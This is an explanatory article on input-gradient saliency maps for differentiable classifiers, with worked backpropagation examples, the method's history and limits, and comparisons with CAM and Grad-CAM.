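# The input gradient as a visualisation for any differentiable classifier

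## What an input gradient is

An input gradient is a list with one number for each value in an image. Each number describes how an image classifier's output would change if that value changed slightly. Researchers can arrange the numbers in the shape of the image to make a picture called a gradient map. Much of the literature calls it a saliency map or a sensitivity map, and the online textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* uses "vanilla gradient".

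### From pixels to a loss

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A 32 by 32 pixel image therefore holds 3,072 numbers. A classifier is a function that takes those numbers and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class it can recognise.

The simplest such function is linear. Georgia Tech's *L2 linear classification annotated*, a set of lecture slides, works through an example with four pixels and three classes (cat, dog and ship). The pixel values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The cat score is the sum of these values multiplied by the cat weights 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, plus a constant of 1.1 called the bias, which gives −96.8. The same calculation with the other classes' weights and biases gives 437.9 for dog and 60.75 for ship (the slide has 61.95 because its sum leaves out the ship bias), so the classifier picks dog.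 A deep network also computes weighted sums, but in many layers, with nonlinear steps in between.

Logits can be negative and need not sum to 1. To turn them into probabilities, the softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classification loss, or cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to a chosen class, which during training is the correct one. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is chosen and 2.41 if the third is chosen.

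The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the derivative of this loss with respect to each logit. It equals the probability of that logit's class, minus one if that class is the chosen one. With the first class chosen, the three derivatives are −0.335, 0.245 and 0.090, so raising the chosen logit lowers the loss and raising either of the others increases it.

An input gradient is the gradient of a single output number, usually either the logit of one class (a logit gradient) or the classification loss (a loss gradient). These two gradients can produce different pictures.

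### One derivative for every input value

A partial derivative measures the effect of a small change in one input while the others stay fixed. In the toy classifier, the cat score's derivative with respect to the fourth pixel is 2.0, so raising that pixel from 2 to 3 raises the cat score by 2. The derivative's sign gives the direction of the effect, and its size gives the strength. For a linear classifier, the derivatives are the weights, so they are the same for every image, whereas in a deep network they depend on the image.

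One could estimate the partial derivatives by changing each input value slightly, one at a time, and rerunning the classifier. That takes 3,072 extra runs for the small image above, and 150,528 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to compute them all in one backward pass.

Here is a network small enough to do by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units, each of which computes a weighted sum and passes it through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

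- h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x2 − 3·x1)
- score = 3·h1 + 5·h2

With x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, the forward pass gives h1 = 3, h2 = 0 and a score of 9. The backward pass starts from the score, whose derivative is 3 with respect to h1 and 5 with respect to h2. A ReLU passes a derivative back unchanged if its input was positive and sets it to zero otherwise, so the 3 stays and the 5 becomes zero. Multiplying the 3 by the weights leading into the first unit gives 6 for x1 and −3 for x2, and these two numbers are the input gradient. As a check, raising x1 by 0.1 raises the score to 9.6, an increase of 6 times the change in x1. The procedure is the same in a large network, except that derivatives reaching a unit along several paths are added together.

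Working backward from the output keeps the computation needed for the gradient low. According to *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (2014), carrying derivatives forward from the inputs needs a separate sweep for each input, while the backward method needs one sweep in total. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that the full gradient often takes only about four to five times as much computation as evaluating the function once. The main drawback is memory use, since the computer has to store the intermediate values from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

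The small network also shows that a gradient describes the score only near the point where it is computed. At the point above, the derivative for x2 is −3, so a small increase in x2 lowers the score. But increasing x2 from 1 to 10 raises the score from 9 to 20, because the second hidden unit switches on along the way, which can't be predicted from the gradient at the starting point.

Most people who know backpropagation know it from training, where it computes how the loss would change if the network's weights changed, with the images held fixed. An optimiser then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, over many images and many steps. An input gradient is instead taken with respect to the image's pixels, and the weights stay fixed at their trained values. To compute it, the backward pass continues past the first layer's weights to the pixels, a step that ordinary training doesn't need.

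### Dense layers, convolutions and transformers

Each unit in a dense layer computes a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer. The layer's structure does not encode which pixels are neighbours. The toy cat, dog and ship classifier is a single dense layer.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The result is a feature map, a grid of activations whose positions correspond to regions of the image. One layer normally produces many feature maps. A convolutional network stacks these layers, often with one or more dense layers at the end.

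A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Its layers then update the tokens through attention, which mixes information from all the tokens in proportions that depend on their content. Some vision transformers add a class token, from which the last layer computes the logits.

All these operations have derivatives, so the chain rule can be applied through them back to the pixels. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026), a paper on interpreting vision models, describes input gradients as giving per-pixel scores "without architectural constraints", whereas Grad-CAM and related methods use a chosen convolutional feature map.

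### Where the idea came from

Using derivatives to study a trained model is older than deep learning. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) cites examples of this practice, called sensitivity analysis, from 1995 and 2003. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues extended it to individual classification decisions in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009; journal version 2010). At the time, most methods for finding important features gave one answer for a whole dataset. Baehrens and colleagues wanted an answer for each case. For a classifier with two classes, they proposed the gradient of the predicted probability at that case, which they called an explanation vector.

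In one of their experiments, a support vector machine (a type of classifier common before deep learning) distinguished twos from eights in 16-by-16 images of handwritten digits. This classifier has no probability to differentiate, so they fitted a smooth approximation that disagreed with it on only 2% of the test digits, and took gradients of that. Moving a two along its explanation vector often added the strokes it needed to become an eight, but some eights never turned into twos when moved along theirs.

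Their chemistry experiment is better evidence, because the gradients could be checked against what chemists already knew. No comparable list of right answers exists for most photographs. They trained a classifier to predict whether a compound causes mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures, and computed gradients for 4,512 test compounds. Nine of ten substructures already known to be toxic had mostly positive gradients, and all five known to counteract toxicity had negative ones. Epoxides, one of the toxic substructures, tend to make a compound mutagenic, but not if the compound is a steroid, and the gradient was just below zero for almost all the steroids containing them. A single ranking of substructures for the whole dataset would not have shown this exception.

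Baehrens and colleagues also described a case in which the method fails. Three clusters of points lie in a horizontal row, with the middle cluster belonging to one class and the outer two to the other, so only horizontal position affects the class. At the centre of the middle cluster, the class probability is at its peak, so its slope and the explanation vector are both zero. Second derivatives can recover the horizontal direction there, but not where the probability is flat over a whole region.

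The application to deep image networks is due to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They began with a linear model, in which the score for class c is

S_c(I) = w_c · I + b_c

where I is the image written out as one long list of values, w_c is the list of weights for that class and b_c is the bias. Here the size of each weight shows how important the matching pixel is. A deep network has no such list of weights, because its score is a highly nonlinear function of the image. But near any particular image I₀, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curved function with a flat one that touches it at that point:

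S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b, with w = ∂S_c/∂I evaluated at I₀

The list w now serves as the weights. It is exactly the logit gradient, and one backward pass computes it. Simonyan and colleagues interpreted large entries as marking the pixels where the smallest change would most affect the score, and they expected those pixels to lie on the object.

They tested that expectation in the localisation task of ILSVRC-2013, an annual contest using ImageNet photos, where entrants had to name an object and draw a box around it. They had trained their convolutional network on 1.2 million images with class labels but no boxes. For each of the network's five most likely classes, they took the pixels in the top 5% of the gradient map as a sample of the object and those in the bottom 30% as a sample of the background. GraphCut, a colour segmentation program, used these samples to divide the whole image into object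 and background, and they drew the box around the largest connected object region. The top-5 error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained with supervision for localisation. The group's entry from the year before, a fully supervised system without deep learning, had an error of 50.0% on the same dataset.

That is a respectable result for a network trained without bounding boxes, and it shows that gradient maps contain information about where objects are, though it is less clear how much. The method used GraphCut segmentation because the map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so the figure measures the map and the segmentation together. Some of the errors also have nothing to do with the map, because a well-placed box with the wrong label counts as a miss, and the network's top five predictions omitted the correct class for 17.7% of validation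 images. Finally, locating the object doesn't establish what the network relied on, which might have been the background.

### Sensitivity and contribution

A bright pixel in a gradient map did not necessarily contribute much to the classifier's decision, as the four-pixel cat score shows.

| Pixel | Value | Derivative of the cat score | Value × derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 0.2 | 11.2 |
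| 2 | 231 | −0.5 | −115.5 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The score is most sensitive to the fourth pixel, by a factor of four. But that pixel is nearly black, so it adds only 4 to the total. The second pixel drives the score so far below zero. A gradient map would show the third column of this table, but explaining the cat score of −96.8 requires the fourth column.

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, use a car detector to illustrate the distinction. Sensitivity concerns what would make an image more or less a car, rather than what makes it a car. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) makes the same point about heatmaps. A heatmap built from gradients indicates which pixels to change, not which ones were pivotal.

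Multiplying each derivative by its input value is the simplest way to turn a gradient into a list of contributions. Montavon and colleagues show that these products add up exactly to the score in ReLU networks without biases, such as the two-input network above, where 6 × 2 + (−3) × 1 = 9. In most other networks, the sum differs from the score. The products also depend on which input value is stored as zero. A pixel stored as zero contributes nothing by this measure, even if the classifier depends heavily on that spot being dark. Because a list of contributions depends on this choice of zero and the gradient doesn't, the list is not simply a better version of a gradient map.

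Sensitivity can also be close to zero where the contribution is large. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of the function 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 0.993, nearly to its limit of 1. But at x = 1 the curve is almost flat, with a derivative of only 0.034. If x were the brightness of a pixel, that pixel would account for the entire rise but barely show up in a gradient map. This is called saturation, and it resembles the zero slope at the peak that Baehrens and colleagues noticed.

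It is also a mistake to read contributions as sensitivities. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) uses a function that subtracts its second input from its first. With inputs of 1 and −1, the prediction is 2 and each input contributes +1. Someone who took these equal contributions as directions for changing the prediction would raise both inputs by the same amount, which would leave the prediction at 2. The gradient is 1 for the first input and −1 for the second, which correctly shows that the inputs have to move in opposite directions.

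Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, measured the correlation between sensitivities and contributions of the value-times-derivative type. They used a small dense network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-variable model of chaos from weather research. With signs included, the correlation lay between −0.08 and 0.02, so the two were close to unrelated. Ignoring signs raised it to at most 0.35. The network was very accurate, so poor training does not explain the gap. However, a forecasting network with three inputs is very different from an image classifier, and the correlation for photographs could well be higher.

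## Which networks allow an input gradient

A classifier has an input gradient if every operation between its input and its output can pass a derivative back. The chain rule needs nothing else, so the classifier can be a convolutional network, a transformer or a few dense layers. It can also be an ordinary computer program with loops and branches, as Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) explain in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*. Whichever branches a program takes, it carries out a sequence of elementary steps on particular numbers, such as additions, multiplications and exponentials. Each step has a known derivative, and software can combine these derivatives from the last step back to the first.

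Training already passes gradients back through every layer after the first, so only the last step back to the pixels is extra. Fleuret's lecture slides *Visualizing the processing in the input* give the code in three lines of PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library. The first line marks the image as the variable to differentiate with respect to, the second runs the model, and the third computes the derivative of one logit. Unlike the Grad-CAM code in the same slides, this code does not have to name a layer.

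*From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (Shu, 2026) uses the same backward procedure to picture internal features in convolutional networks, vision transformers and the language model GPT-2 small. The method uses ordinary derivatives but corrects them at chosen points in the backward pass, so the results are not plain input gradients.

### The backward step, layer by layer

At each layer, the backward pass starts with one derivative for every output value and has to produce one for every input value.

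For a dense layer y = Wx + b, backpropagation multiplies the derivatives with respect to y by the transpose of W to get the derivatives with respect to x. Each input value's derivative is the sum of the derivatives of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. The bias doesn't appear because adding a constant doesn't change a derivative.

A convolution follows the same rule with shared weights. Suppose a kernel with weights 3 and 1 slides along four values, giving the outputs 3·x1 + x2, 3·x2 + x3 and 3·x3 + x4. If the derivatives at the outputs are 1, 0 and 2, the derivatives at x1, x2, x3 and x4 are 3, 1, 6 and 2. Padding the output derivatives with a zero at each end and sliding the flipped kernel (1, 3) along them gives the same four numbers. Simonyan and colleagues give the general form, a convolution with the flipped kernel.

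A ReLU passes the derivative back only where its input was positive, as in the earlier example. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small region of a feature map, so it sends the whole derivative back to that value's position.

Softmax attention takes more work. To update one token, an attention head compares that token's query, a list of numbers computed from the token, with a key for every token. This gives one score per token. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of a third set of lists, the values. Take two tokens whose values are the single numbers 2 and 6, with weights 0.25 and 0.75, so that the output is 5. A derivative of 1 arriving at the output goes back by two routes:

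- **Through the values.** Each value receives its own weight, 0.25 or 0.75.
- **Through the scores.** Each score receives its weight times the gap between its value and the output. That is 0.25 × (2 − 5) = −0.75 for the first token and 0.75 × (6 − 5) = 0.75 for the second.

Raising the second token's score raises the output because that token's value is above the current average. The derivative continues from the scores to the queries and keys, then through dense layers to the tokens. The input gradient includes this second route through the scores, which a picture of the attention weights alone leaves out.

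The other parts of a vision transformer are simpler to differentiate. An addition copies the derivative to both inputs. Cutting the image into patches only rearranges the values, so each derivative goes back to the pixel its value came from.

### A network without convolutions

The following classifier has two inputs, two hidden units and two classes, with no biases and no convolutions:

- hidden weights: [[1, −1], [2, 1]], followed by a ReLU
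- output weights: [[1, 0.5], [0, −0.25]]

For the input x = (1, 2), the weighted sums in the hidden layer are 1 − 2 = −1 and 2 + 2 = 4. The ReLU turns these into 0 and 4. The logits are 0.5 × 4 = 2 for class 1 and −0.25 × 4 = −1 for class 2.

The gradient of the class 1 logit starts from the first row of output weights, (1, 0.5). The first hidden unit is off, so its derivative is zero, which leaves (0, 0.5). Multiplying 0.5 by the second unit's incoming weights, 2 and 1, gives (1, 0.5).

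For the loss gradient, softmax turns the logits into probabilities of 0.953 and 0.047. With class 1 as the chosen class, the derivative of the loss is 0.953 − 1 = −0.047 with respect to the first logit and 0.047 with respect to the second. The derivative with respect to the second hidden unit is therefore 0.5 × (−0.047) + (−0.25) × 0.047, or about −0.036. Multiplying this by 2 and 1 again gives about **(−0.071, −0.036)**. The signs are negative because raising either input makes class 1 more probable and so lowers the loss.

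This calculation does not depend on a grid of positions. Simonyan and colleagues made the same point in 2013, when they compared their gradients with the deconvolutional network, an earlier tool for visualising what convolutional layers respond to. The two methods give almost the same result for convolutional layers, differing only at the ReLU. But gradients can visualise units in any layer, "not just a convolutional one", and the class scores they visualised came from a dense layer.

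### Same function, same input gradient

The input gradient is the derivative of the output with respect to the input, so it depends on the function a network computes and not on how its layers compute it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this property implementation invariance. It means that two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs should receive identical explanations. They argue that without it, an explanation could depend on which weights training happened to reach, because several sets of weights in a network often compute the same function.

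In the network above, we can multiply the second hidden unit's incoming weights by 10, to 20 and 10, and divide its outgoing weights by 10, to 0.05 and −0.025. The unit's activation rises from 4 to 40, but the logits stay the same for every input. The logit gradient for class 1 is 0.05 × (20, 10) = (1, 0.5), as before.

Gradients with respect to weights do change. The derivative of the first logit with respect to the second unit's outgoing weight equals the unit's activation, so it goes from 4 to 40. Kim (2026) studies the consequences in *Same Function, Different Gradients*. In a transformer, one can multiply an attention head's query weights by some number and divide its key weights by the same number without changing any output. This rescales the weight gradients, which engineers use to decide which heads to remove when they shrink a model. Kim rewrote language classifiers this way and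 compared the three heads with the largest gradients before and after. In the median case, only one head was in the top three both times. In the largest of 14 tests that also removed heads, two versions of one sentiment classifier made identical predictions at first. After Kim removed the 22 heads with the lowest gradient rankings from each version, one had an accuracy of 50.92%, about what guessing between two classes would give, and the other 94.84%. Kim notes that such rewriting never changes the input gradient of the loss, but may change gradients with respect to internal activations.

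Some popular explanation methods lack implementation invariance even though they also work backward from the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks as an example:

- f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Their inner parts differ only when x1 is below 1, and there both networks output zero, so f and g are the same function. At x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, both output 1 and have the input gradient (1, −1). DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation at a reference input and divides the change in output among the inputs. With a reference of (0, 0), its standard "Rescale" rule assigns 1.5 and −0.5 to the inputs of f, but 2 and −1 to the inputs of g. A table in Sarpong and Commey's survey lists DeepLIFT under this rule as invariant, which the example contradicts. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the input gradient that also discards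 negative derivatives at each ReLU. For f, it gives x2 a value of zero at every input, even where raising x2 lowers the output.

Methods built entirely from true input gradients keep the property. The 2023 paper *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* lists SmoothGrad among the methods that satisfy it. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image.

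Implementation invariance is a limited guarantee. Two classifiers with the same accuracy are usually different functions, so their gradient maps can differ. Even two classifiers that agree on every image a computer can store can have different gradients, because image files hold only whole numbers. For example, the functions x and x + sin(2πx) are equal at every whole number, but their slopes there are 1 and about 7.3. Implementation invariance also isn't evidence that an explanation is good, since a method that returned a blank picture for every network would have it too.

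### When there is no useful gradient

**Models behind an interface.** Many commercial models are available only through an interface that accepts an input and returns an output. Backpropagation needs the weights and intermediate values, so an outside user can't run it. The user can still estimate derivatives by changing one input value at a time, which is slow. Baydin and colleagues timed both approaches on a chemistry formula with 50 variables. Compared with evaluating the formula once, backward differentiation took about twice as long, and estimating the derivatives with small changes took about 29 times as long.

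The estimate is also less accurate, because a large change in the input misses the curvature of the function and the effect of a very small one is lost in rounding error. Suppose an interface to the two-class network above rounded probabilities to two decimals. The true derivative of the class 1 probability with respect to x1 is 0.068. Raising x1 by 0.01 would leave the reported probability at 0.95, giving an estimate of zero, and raising it by 0.1 would change it to 0.96, giving an estimate of 0.1. If the interface returned only the winning class, small changes in the input would almost always leave the output unchanged.

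The usual alternatives for such models cover parts of the image and record how the output changes. They need many runs, and they measure the effect of removing part of the image rather than the slope. One can also fit a differentiable model to the outputs and take its gradient, as Baehrens and colleagues did for their digit classifier, but the accuracy of that gradient depends on how well the fitted model matches the original.

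**Decision trees.** A decision tree compares input values with thresholds and returns a fixed number for each combination of results. If a tree returns 0.9 when a pixel's brightness is above 0.5 and 0.2 otherwise, its derivative is zero on both sides of the threshold and undefined at it. Random forests and boosted trees combine the outputs of many trees, so their derivatives are also zero between thresholds. For these models, Sarpong and Commey point to TreeSHAP, which uses the structure of the trees instead of derivatives to compute each input's share of a prediction exactly.

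Rounding produces flat steps, so a network that rounds its activations has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Engineers who train such networks commonly ignore the rounding during the backward pass. The resulting input gradient looks plausible, but it is not the derivative of the network that made the prediction.

The derivative can be propagated back through max-pooling, which passes on the value it selects, but not through a step that passes on only the position of the largest value. For example, suppose one network picks the most promising region of a photo and a second network classifies a crop of that region. The gradient map will be blank outside the crop, although pixels there helped determine where the crop was taken from.

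**Expert routing.** Some large networks contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Automatic differentiation follows the operations that the program ran, so the gradient describes only the experts that ran. Suppose the router chooses an expert that computes 2x if x is below 3, and one that computes 10 − x otherwise. At x = 2.9 the output is 5.8 and the slope is 2. At x = 3.1 the output is 6.9 and the slope is −1. The gradient at x = 2.9 doesn't show the jump at x = 3. Some designs multiply each expert's output by its router score. The gradient then includes the effect of the input on those scores, but it still doesn't show the effect of switching experts.

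**ReLU corners.** A ReLU has no single slope at exactly zero, so software has to assign one. Simonyan and colleagues use a rule that gives zero, as does Fleuret. The choice rarely matters. Sundararajan and colleagues note that networks made of ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling have well-defined derivatives except on a set of measure zero, which a randomly drawn input has no chance of landing in. When an input does land there, implementation invariance can fail. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, which has a slope of 1, but at x = 0 the software returns a slope of 0.

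The change in gradient across a corner matters more in practice. In a network whose only nonlinear steps are ReLUs, the gradient stays constant until some unit switches on or off, and then it jumps. In the two-class network above, the first hidden unit switches on when x1 exceeds x2. Moving from (1.9, 2) to (2.1, 2) raises the class 1 logit only from 2.9 to 3.2, but changes its gradient from (1, 0.5) to (2, −0.5), flipping the sign for x2. Sarpong and Commey connect these jumps to attacks that alter an image slightly, leave the prediction nearly unchanged and produce a very different map.

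Networks with ReLUs can also saturate completely. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, stays at 1 once x passes 1, so its gradient there is exactly zero.

### Text

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an identification number. These numbers are only labels, so a derivative with respect to them would be meaningless. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of often hundreds of numbers that it learned in training. The computation after this step is differentiable, so researchers take the gradient with respect to the embeddings. *GrAInS* (2025), a method for steering language models and models that combine language with images, includes this plain gradient as an option, but Integrated Gradients was the most reliable in its experiments. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced Integrated Gradients,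 which adds up input gradients along a straight line from a neutral starting input to the real one.

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) treats such methods as derived from the image saliency map. It contrasts them with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into interpretable features but need much more compute and are more tied to one architecture.

The gradient at the embeddings contains hundreds of numbers per token, and a reader wants one. There are several ways to get it:

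- *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) uses the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares.
- *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values, as one of its baselines.
- *ABLE* (2026) uses the dot product of the gradient with the embedding itself.

These choices can change which token ranks first, as two made-up tokens with two-number embeddings show.

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | L2 norm | L1 norm | Dot product |
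|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (0, 3) | 3.0 | 3 | 0 |
| B | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |

The L2 norm ranks token A first, while the other two measures rank token B first. The norms measure sensitivity, while the dot product measures contribution and can be negative because it multiplies values by their derivatives. Colour images pose the same problem on a smaller scale, since each pixel has three numbers.

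Scoring a group of tokens also requires choosing how to combine their norms. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* scores a source, such as a passage in the prompt, by summing the norms of its tokens. Norms are never negative, so a long passage can outscore a short one just by having more tokens.

The choice of output to differentiate also matters. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) compared how prompt tokens rank when the output is a generated token's logit, its probability or its log-probability. The rank correlation was 0.57 between the logit and the log-probability, and 0.47 between the log-probability and the probability. A plain gradient at a single input can't produce the second figure, because the gradients of the probability and the log-probability differ there only by a positive factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged. So these figures probably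 differ from what a user of plain gradients would find.

A small step away from a token's embedding usually leads to a point that belongs to no token, so the gradient describes inputs that nobody could type. Methods based on these gradients can still reveal real faults. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. They found that the phrase "how many" correctly counted as evidence for a numeric answer, but the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no answer.

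### Tables, sound and molecules

For a table of data, the gradient has one number per column, and these numbers are hard to compare because the columns come in different units. Suppose a dense network scores loan applicants, and its derivative is 0.00002 per dollar of income and 0.1 per year of employment. If incomes typically vary by $30,000 and employment by five years, the effects per typical variation are 0.6 and 0.5, so income has the larger effect despite its much smaller derivative. Pixels mostly avoid this problem because they share one scale. Yes-or-no columns are also a problem, since the derivative describes a small change, such as from 0 to 0.01, which no applicant can make. It is better to switch the column from 0 to 1 and run the model again, which takes little compute when there are only a few dozen columns.

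A recording of speech might hold 16,000 measurements of air pressure per second, so the input gradient for a one-second clip is a list of 16,000 derivatives, few of which a person could interpret individually. Many audio classifiers first convert the sound to a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. The gradient with respect to the spectrogram gives a picture much like an image's gradient map, in which a bright spot might correspond to 3,000 hertz at half a second into the clip. If separate software computes the spectrogram before the network runs, the backward pass will stop at the spectrogram.

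Sundararajan and colleagues also tried Integrated Gradients on networks that predict whether a molecule will act on a given biological target. In one network, several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores even though they were bonded to different neighbours. Because of a flaw, the architecture didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so all atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed equally to the prediction.

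## What CAM and Grad-CAM require from a network

A layer-based map is a heatmap of the activations in one internal layer, weighted by how much they matter for a class. Class activation mapping (CAM) and its successor, Grad-CAM, are the best-known methods for making one. Unlike an input gradient, both need a layer whose values form a grid, and CAM also restricts what can come after that layer.

### CAM

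Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced CAM for convolutional networks that end in a particular way. The last convolutional layer produces feature maps f_k(x, y), where k numbers the maps and (x, y) is a position in the grid. Global average pooling reduces each map to the average of its values, and a single linear layer computes the class scores from these averages. Zhou and colleagues write the average as a sum, which only rescales it, and leave out the bias. The score for class c is then

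S_c = Σ_k w_k^c · Σ_(x,y) f_k(x, y)

where w_k^c is the weight that connects map k to class c. The order of the sums doesn't affect the total, so one can combine the maps at each position first:

M_c(x, y) = Σ_k w_k^c · f_k(x, y)

The grid M_c is the class activation map. Its values add up to the class score, and enlarging it to the size of the image gives the heatmap.

Suppose a network has two feature maps on a 2 by 2 grid, [[4, 1], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [1, 3]]. The weights are 2 and −1 for cat, and −1 and 3 for dog. Each class's map is the weighted sum of the feature maps. The cat map is [[8, 2], [−1, −3]], whose entries add up to the cat score of 6. The dog map is [[−4, −1], [3, 9]], whose entries add up to the dog score of 7. The evidence for a cat is at the top of the image and the evidence for a dog is at the bottom.

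CAM therefore shows contributions to the class score rather than sensitivities, but the contributions come from cells of a deep feature map. Each cell usually depends on a much larger area of the image than the square it covers in the heatmap.

The derivation works only if the pooled feature maps connect directly to the class scores. If a dense layer and a ReLU come in between, no single weight links a feature map to a class. Many networks of the time ended in several dense layers, so Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild them. They replaced the last layers of AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet with a convolutional layer of 1,024 feature maps, a pooling layer and a new output layer, then trained the modified networks further on 1.3 million ImageNet photos.

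"Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization" reports that rebuilding a network for CAM lowers accuracy by 1–2% in most cases. That roughly matches the increases in top-5 error for VGGnet and GoogLeNet, but top-1 error rose by 2.2 percentage points for VGGnet, 3.1 for GoogLeNet and 8.5 for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's increase to 2.3 points. Another drawback is that the heatmap explains the rebuilt network, not the original one.

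### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the rebuilding by computing the weights from gradients. Let y^c be the logit of class c, and let A^k be the feature maps of a chosen convolutional layer, each with Z positions. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight equal to its average derivative:

α_k^c = (1/Z) · Σ_(i,j) ∂y^c / ∂A^k_ij

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

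L^c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c · A^k)

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to show only evidence in favour of the class. Without it, the maps sometimes also highlighted other objects and located the right one less accurately.

In the cat and dog example, raising any value in the first feature map by 1 raises the cat score by 2, so all four derivatives are 2 and so is their average. The other weights also match CAM's. The Grad-CAM maps are therefore [[8, 2], [0, 0]] for cat and [[0, 0], [3, 9]] for dog, which are the CAM maps with negative values set to 0. If the network takes a true average instead of a sum, all the weights shrink by the same factor, which doesn't change how the maps look.

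Grad-CAM removed CAM's restriction on the layers after the feature maps. Any differentiable computation can follow the maps, including several dense layers, a caption generator or a system that answers questions about the image. The network needs no changes or retraining.

Grad-CAM still needs feature maps, and someone has to choose the layer they come from. The formula therefore needs more than derivatives, although *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (Sahar, Madni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as applicable to any differentiable network. In the two-class dense network from the previous section, the hidden activations are 0 and 4, and the derivatives of the class 1 logit with respect to them are 1 and 0.5. Treating each hidden unit as a feature map with a single position gives ReLU(1 × 0 + 0.5 × 4) = 2, which is one number for the whole input, with no locations to draw. The input gradient,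 (1, 0.5), still has one value for each component of the input.

Sahar and colleagues propose ADAPT-CAM, which uses second derivatives and sets its parameters separately for each image. It also starts from the feature maps of a chosen layer.

### What layer-based maps do well

For VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers, Grad-CAM produces a 14 by 14 map of 196 values from the last convolutional layer, while the input gradient of the same photo has 150,528 derivatives. Grad-CAM maps usually show a few smooth blobs. Computing one takes one forward pass and only part of a backward pass, which can stop at the chosen layer.

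The maps also differ clearly between classes. For a photo of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the CAM for "dome" covered the round upper part and the CAM for "palace" covered the flat lower part. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 crowdworkers visualisations of photos that contained two kinds of object, and asked which object each visualisation was made for. With guided backpropagation, a modified gradient, the workers were right 44.44% of the time, while guessing between two answers would give about 50%. Multiplying the same visualisations by the Grad-CAM map raised accuracy to 61.23%.

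This experiment did not include plain input gradients, which can carry more class information than guided backpropagation. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) compared maps for the most likely and least likely class on 1,000 ImageNet photos. The two maps were almost the same for guided backpropagation (a correlation close to 1) but negatively correlated for Grad-CAM, as one would hope if evidence for one class counts against the other. Gradients summed over channels with their signs kept also gave a negative correlation. Some of Grad-CAM's advantage may therefore come from keeping signs until the last step, whereas many gradient maps show only absolute values.

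An experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues shows how a coarse map can be useful. They trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on other images from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test set. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the model was using gender. The training images supported this explanation independently of the maps, since 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set.

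A compact map loses fine detail. In a 224-pixel photo, each cell of a 14 by 14 grid covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues note that a Grad-CAM map can locate a cat but can't show why the network calls it a tiger cat, since the stripes are too fine. They multiplied the map by guided backpropagation to recover that detail, but the combined picture also has guided backpropagation's faults.

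### How the map depends on the layer

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer, where they expect the best compromise between meaningful features and spatial detail. Rebuffi and colleagues found that Grad-CAM gave meaningful maps only at this layer, so an earlier layer may not give a useful map despite its finer grid.

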